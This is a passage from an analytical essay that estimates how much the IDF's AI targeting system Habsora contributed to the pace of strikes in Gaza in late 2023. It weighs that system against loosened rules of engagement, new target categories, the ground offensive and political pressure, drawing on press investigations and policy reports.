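The best evidence that Habsora played a large role is testimony from +972 Magazine's sources that the army ran out of worthwhile targets in earlier wars. They remembered 100 to 200 strikes a day, which suggests a bank of 2,100 to 4,200 such targets for three weeks in 2014 and 1,000 to 2,000 for ten days in 2021. In 2023, the army passed the 2021 figure within a week. A bank of 4,000 would have lasted about seven days at the initial pace, which fits the slowdown after 12 October. The army would still have needed some 11,000 more targets to reach 15,000.

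According to The Washington Post's two sources, the army was able to keep up the bombing largely because Habsora refilled its target bank. This is the most direct published testimony for that claim, but Habsora's contribution is hard to quantify because the Post did not say over what period it produced the "hundreds of additional targets". A few hundred would have been a large part of the supply if they came every couple of days, but would have lasted only about a day if that was the total.

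The emptying of target banks in earlier wars is weaker evidence of Habsora's effect than it first appears. In 2014, after the point at which the sources remembered running out of targets, the army struck at least another 1,000, and perhaps as many as 4,000, without Habsora. It had evidently run out only of good targets, and an army willing to hit less valuable ones could continue for weeks.

In 2021, the target bank ran out even though the army had Habsora. If the system's suggestions were enough to keep the bank full, they should have done so then, when the air force was striking a third as many targets a day as in 2023. Officers at the time thought the bank had stayed full. The Jerusalem Post's *The AI game changer* quotes a senior officer who said after that war that the army could fight as long as it needed "with more and more new targets". The same article reports that the army had gathered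 thousands of targets in Gaza over the previous two years and hundreds more in real time with Unit 8200's programs, but the army struck only 1,500. An army with thousands of targets on file can still run out of ones it considers worth bombing, and the length of its list then depends partly on how low it sets its standard.

### The doubts of outside experts

Noah Sylvia's first commentary for RUSI gives another reason to doubt that software removed the limit on targets. Even if Habsora suggested targets quickly, commanders would probably want several people to cross-check each one before a strike. That would occupy many of the Directorate's analysts and use up some of the time the software had saved.

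Sylvia partly changed his mind after the reports on Lavender. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from July 2024, he wrote that the "sheer number of targets" lent weight to the argument that people were not fully creating, or at least not thoroughly analyzing, each one. He repeated the point a year later in *The Israeli Military’s Use of AI in Gaza* (2025), where he also concluded that the IDF was using AI to expand and speed up its targeting. But his argument isn't independent evidence of Habsora's role, because it infers the role of AI from the number of strikes, and that inference is what is in question.

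People could also have reviewed about 430 targets a day. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target factory around the clock early in the war, and that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. If 100 soldiers were on duty at any time and all of them vetted targets, they could have handled 480 a day even at five hours each. Not all of them were vetting, but few targets would have needed the full five hours. These figures don't show how carefully the soldiers worked, but the pace alone isn't evidence that nobody reviewed the targets.

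Sylvia also acknowledged that outsiders can't judge the reported claims without full access to the IDF's systems. Human Rights Watch analyzed four Israeli military tools, including the Gospel and Lavender, in September 2024. It wrote that it had not been possible to document when and where the army was using them, or how much it combined them with other intelligence methods. The organization strongly criticized the tools and had good reason to publish any evidence of heavy use it found.

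The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024), by the legal scholars Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin, warns that very little is publicly known about Israel's AI programs beyond "a few public relations pieces and some investigative reporting". The same paragraph says Israel relied on these programs to attack "thousands" of assets of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. That may be right, but the paper cites no count.

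### The IDF's later account

In November 2023 the IDF presented Habsora as a way to produce targets fast. By February 2024, when it answered a freedom of information request from the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), it was emphasizing how little the system does without people. According to ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*, the army replied that a person independently examines the intelligence behind every recommendation and then advises whether to approve the target, and that at least one other party reviews the decision. Eleven days later, the army's legal corps added that its use of the system was fully consistent with Israeli and international law. ACRI was not satisfied and asked the attorney general for an outside investigation. Its summary of the replies doesn't give the number of recommendations the system made or the number that analysts rejected.

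In June 2024 the IDF published a longer statement, which it updated on 19 October 2026. In the current version, an analyst may not identify a target from the tools' output alone, and the tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own". Most of this position predates the update. Ten days after the original appeared, Schmitt reported for the Lieber Institute that the Gospel doesn't pick targets, that its suggestions alone are not a sufficient basis for a strike, and that a more senior officer has to approve the analyst's decision. His summary doesn't include the phrase about generating targets, and the IDF doesn't mark what it changed, so the exact words could date from either version. So could the questions and answers at the end, including one about whether Habsora or Lavender "independently" generated targets.

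The two accounts are compatible. In the 2023 announcement, too, an analyst reviewed the system's recommendations, and the newer statement also describes a tool that makes analysts more efficient. The main change is in how the IDF uses the word "target". In 2023, it wrote of automatic tools that "produce targets". In the later statement, nothing is a target until an analyst has identified it, so by definition software can't generate one. The denial is about who makes the decision, so it would hold even if all 15,000 targets had started as suggestions from Habsora that analysts then approved.

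The IDF had reason to give both accounts. In November 2023 it had just suffered the worst intelligence failure in its recent history, and an impressive targeting system suited its announcement, which promised that Hamas operatives were "not immune", wherever they hid. By 2024 it was answering reports of a "mass assassination factory", and South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice had raised the question of whether software was making decisions about bombing, so it had good reason to stress the role of people. The first account probably overstates Habsora's output, and the second understates its importance.

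## What else raised the number of strikes

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, with Hamas fighters still inside Israel, the army's leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to attack thousands of people and places that had never been a priority in earlier wars in Gaza. The order also let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Kingsley (2024) describes it in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The army issued the order before it had used up its target bank and needed Habsora to refill it.

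### More kinds of target

"Power targets" are high-rises and public buildings that the army hits largely to put pressure on the population, according to intelligence sources. They made up 1,329 of the targets in the first five days of the 2023 war, or about half. +972 Magazine reports that there were nine in the whole of the 2021 war, all of them high-rises. The strike rate rose from 136 targets a day in the 2021 war to 537 in those five days, and power targets account for about 265 of the extra 401, or two-thirds.

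That share may be too high, because the army may have used the category more broadly in 2023. It counted 312 power targets in the Al-Furqan neighborhood alone, and it might have classified some of those buildings differently in 2021. But even excluding all power targets, the army struck about 270 targets a day in those five days, twice the 2021 rate.

Power targets take little intelligence work to find. A former intelligence official told the magazine that "there is no building that does not have something of Hamas in it". Another source, who took part in earlier wars, recalled instructions to look for high-rises with half a floor that the army could attribute to Hamas. Software might speed up that search, but analysts had managed it without Habsora in 2014. The army's reluctance to destroy so many buildings seems to have kept the number low until 2023.

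The other new category was the homes of junior militants. Limor (2023), in *From Iran and Hezbollah to Gaza and Lebanon*, reported on 12 October that officials were changing their existing plans, and that the bombing would include people who had previously "benefited from immunity". Under the order that Kingsley describes, officers could attack the lowest-ranking fighters at home among their relatives. Officers could also attack lookouts, money changers and small ammunition stores.

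Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If each had a separate home, the army could have struck homes alone for 70 days at its average rate of 429 targets a day. But it still had to work out where each member was living. Kingsley reports that the army had long kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, but there were too many calls for officers to follow by hand. They used automated systems to check whether a phone was near its owner's address and to flag the owner's calls, which Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to. Software probably mattered more for finding homes than for any other kind of target. The army's running totals don't show how many of the 15,000 targets were homes.

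### Higher limits and fewer checks

The army has four levels of permitted risk to civilians: none, up to five deaths, up to ten and up to 20. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers often approved a strike only after concluding that it would hurt no civilians, and the limit rarely reached ten. On 7 October, the limit of 20 became standard. The Washington Post gives similar figures. Tal Mimran, the former legal adviser, told the paper that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the number in this war at about 15 for a low-level militant.

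A higher limit on civilian deaths gives the army more targets to strike even if it finds no new ones. +972 Magazine's sources said the army had files on the vast majority of potential targets in Gaza, including homes, and that each file gave the number of civilians a strike would probably kill. If the army raises the limit from five to 20, officers can immediately strike the targets marked six to 20 as well. This may help explain how the army could run out of targets in 2021 with thousands on file, and strike ten times as many two years later.

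An order of 8 October also limited the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger to 500 a day. Military officials told The New York Times that its purpose was to cap the number of strikes. Twenty-five strikes at the maximum risk allowed for each strike would have reached the limit. The army dropped it two days later, around the time that the count was rising fastest. The totals were published too far apart in time to show whether the strikes sped up before or after the change.

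The army also spent less time on each target. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that emptying a high-rise before a strike used to take two or three hours of phone calls, warning missiles and drone checks. After the order of 7 October, the army no longer required "roof knocks", small projectiles that warn residents to leave, and officers told the Times that they rarely used them.

Officers also began to estimate civilian harm more quickly. Tracing the phones of a building's residents could take more than an hour. For most strikes, officers instead used a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors, and they assumed that a building's residents had fled at the same rate as their neighbors.

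The Washington Post reports a similar cut in the checks on Lavender. Before the war, an analyst needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm one of its predictions. When the war began, the army reduced this to one, and some soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. Three officers told the Times that in their units it was enough for a man to be listed in Lavender, though the IDF denies that this was its policy. If checking limited how many targets analysts could approve, halving the work per target would let the same staff approve up to twice as many.

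The evidence that these changes led to more deaths is stronger than the evidence that they raised the number of targets. Kingsley cites Airwars, which documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded anywhere in a comparable period. But 136 strikes are about 1 percent of the 11,000 targets the army had struck by 1 November. The higher limit may also have allowed many other strikes that killed fewer people than officers expected, or whose victims nobody recorded.

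### The ground offensive

Israeli troops began their first extended stay in Gaza in the last days of October, after several days of short raids (Michigan Public, 2023). Their arrival gave the army a new supply of targets. On 5 November, the IDF announced that it had struck over 2,500 targets since ground operations began "a little over a week ago", all within the 35 days. In the same update, it said jets had hit a tunnel shaft and a rooftop site based on what captured Hamas members had told interrogators, so it didn't need Habsora to learn about those two targets.

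The air force's figure of around 5,000 real-time strikes came out on 11 November, a day after the announcement of 15,000 targets, so at most a few hundred of the strikes are likely to fall outside that total. The Jerusalem Post (2023) breaks the figure down into about 3,300 strikes by jets, 860 by helicopters and over 570 by drones. The army didn't say when the count began, but it said that the strikes assisted ground forces, which suggests late October.

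The 5,000 real-time strikes probably include some from before the ground offensive began in late October, unless the army was counting in different units. On 13 November, the IDF (2023) reported 4,300 strikes by aircraft and ground forces together, again without giving a period. If both counts had started with the ground offensive, the 13 November count should be larger, since it covers two more days and includes the ground forces' own fire.

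The figure of 4,300 is consistent with the 2,500 from 5 November; the difference is 1,800 targets in eight days. At that pace, the ground offensive would have accounted for roughly 3,600 targets by 10 November, about a quarter of the 15,000. If all 5,000 real-time strikes were part of the offensive, its share would be a third.

This helps to explain why the rate stayed high in November, but it doesn't explain the roughly 9,000 targets the army had already struck before the offensive began. A ground offensive also doesn't always bring a high rate. Israel sent troops into Gaza in 2008–09 and 2014 but not in 2012, and it struck more targets per day in 2012 than in either of the other two conflicts.

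### Munitions and political pressure

Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, according to Kingsley, which is about 610 a day. It had used almost exactly as many per day in Lebanon in 2006, so the air force could already bomb at this pace 17 years earlier. A shortage of aircraft therefore can't explain the lower rates in Gaza's earlier wars. Munitions only became a constraint later. By November, two officers said, the air force was running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones, and the army began to conserve ammunition.

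Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted the army to bomb even more. *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence* relays a report by the Israeli journalist Nahum Barnea about a meeting on 9 October. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, told Netanyahu that the army was bombing 1,500 targets a day. That was probably the total so far, because the army's public count that day was just over 1,100. Netanyahu banged on the table and asked, "Why not 5,000?" When told that the army lacked the intelligence for so many strikes, he answered, "I'm not interested in targets."

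If this second-hand account of a closed meeting is accurate, the demand for a very high rate came from the top, two days into the war, and had nothing to do with what software could supply. But in the same account, the chief of staff answered that the army didn't have enough targets, which is the problem Habsora was built to solve. The pressure also reached the analysts. Five officers told the Times that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day.

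### The same orders without Habsora

If the army had given the same orders but had no Habsora, the rate would probably have been much lower in some parts of the 35 days but not in others.

In the first six days the army struck 3,600 targets, many of them power targets, mostly from a list it had prepared before the war. Habsora may have helped to fill that list, but analysts had years to work on it and could have found several thousand targets without Habsora. Most of the roughly 3,600 targets of the ground offensive would also have turned up without it, as troops met resistance. Together these make about 7,200 targets, or 206 a day over the 35 days, slightly more than in any earlier Gaza war.

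That leaves about 7,800 targets, most of them from the two weeks between the opening bombardment and the ground offensive. Habsora could have been essential only for these. The army would probably have found some of them without it, since the new rules had opened up old files and made far more buildings eligible. If the army had kept finding and striking 136 a day, as in 2021, it would have reached about 11,100 targets in all, or 317 a day. That is about a quarter below the actual rate, but still well above the rates in the earlier wars.

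These calculations depend on guesses about which targets needed software, so the real loss could be larger or smaller. But they suggest that the orders given in October 2023 would have produced the heaviest bombing Gaza had seen even without Habsora, and that losing it would have slowed the bombing mainly after the first week.

The effect of Habsora without those orders is easier to judge, because the army has used it that way. In 2021 the army had the system and stricter rules, and its strike rate was close to that of previous wars. It still had the system in early 2024, after tightening the rules again, but its use of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November 2023 to fewer than 2,500 a month from February through May. Neither case isolates Habsora's effect, because the software had improved since 2021 and much of what the army wanted to destroy was already gone by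 2024. Still, both indicate that Habsora doesn't produce a high strike rate on its own.

### How the causes work together

People who think AI was decisive can accept all of this and still argue that the orders would have achieved much less without the software, because an army can't attack tens of thousands of junior militants if it can't find them. +972 Magazine's sources made this point about Habsora, saying that senior Hamas officials go into the tunnels when a war starts, but the system lets the army locate the homes of relatively junior operatives. Some of the people who spoke to The Washington Post went further and argued that automation had enabled the army to accept more civilian deaths, because it made large numbers of targets easy to generate.

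The total number of targets can't show how much the software contributed, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose analysts can examine 100 possible targets a day by hand and 300 with software, and that they approve 30 percent under strict rules and 90 percent under loose ones. With strict rules and no software, they approve 30 targets a day. Adding only the software raises this to 90, and so does loosening only the rules. Doing both raises it to 270, which is 240 more than at the start. Each change alone would have added 60. The other 120 appear only when both change, so they can't be credited to either one. Someone who knows only the final 270 can't work out how much either change would have added by itself.

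In Gaza the causes also affected each other. RUSI notes that armies often apply looser rules to strikes on targets that appear suddenly, and that the IDF seems to have shifted toward such strikes as it used up its target bank. The legal scholar Asaf Lubin, quoted by Arab News, thinks that technology and "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, helped to loosen the review of targets. That may help explain why analysts later skipped checks, but it is less likely to explain the order of 7 October, which the army issued within hours of the attack. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel faced an existential threat.

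Later research has described this interaction without measuring it. Sylvia argued in 2025 that a military's operating procedures ultimately determine the impact of its AI. The same system could make a campaign more discriminating if the threshold for identifying a target is high, or effectively indiscriminate if it is low. This is a good reason not to treat Habsora as a cause with a fixed effect, but it doesn't tell us how many of the 15,000 targets to attribute to Habsora.

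Later wars won't necessarily make it easier to separate AI's effect from other causes. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* reports that the army went on to use its AI tools from Gaza in its invasion of southern Lebanon. A high strike count there would be hard to attribute to AI for the same reason, because the army had also spent years preparing targets for a war with Hezbollah.

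The army may not be able to fully separate the effect of AI from the other causes. Former senior officials told The Washington Post that reports to commanders didn't indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One doubted that even the person preparing the report knew which it was.
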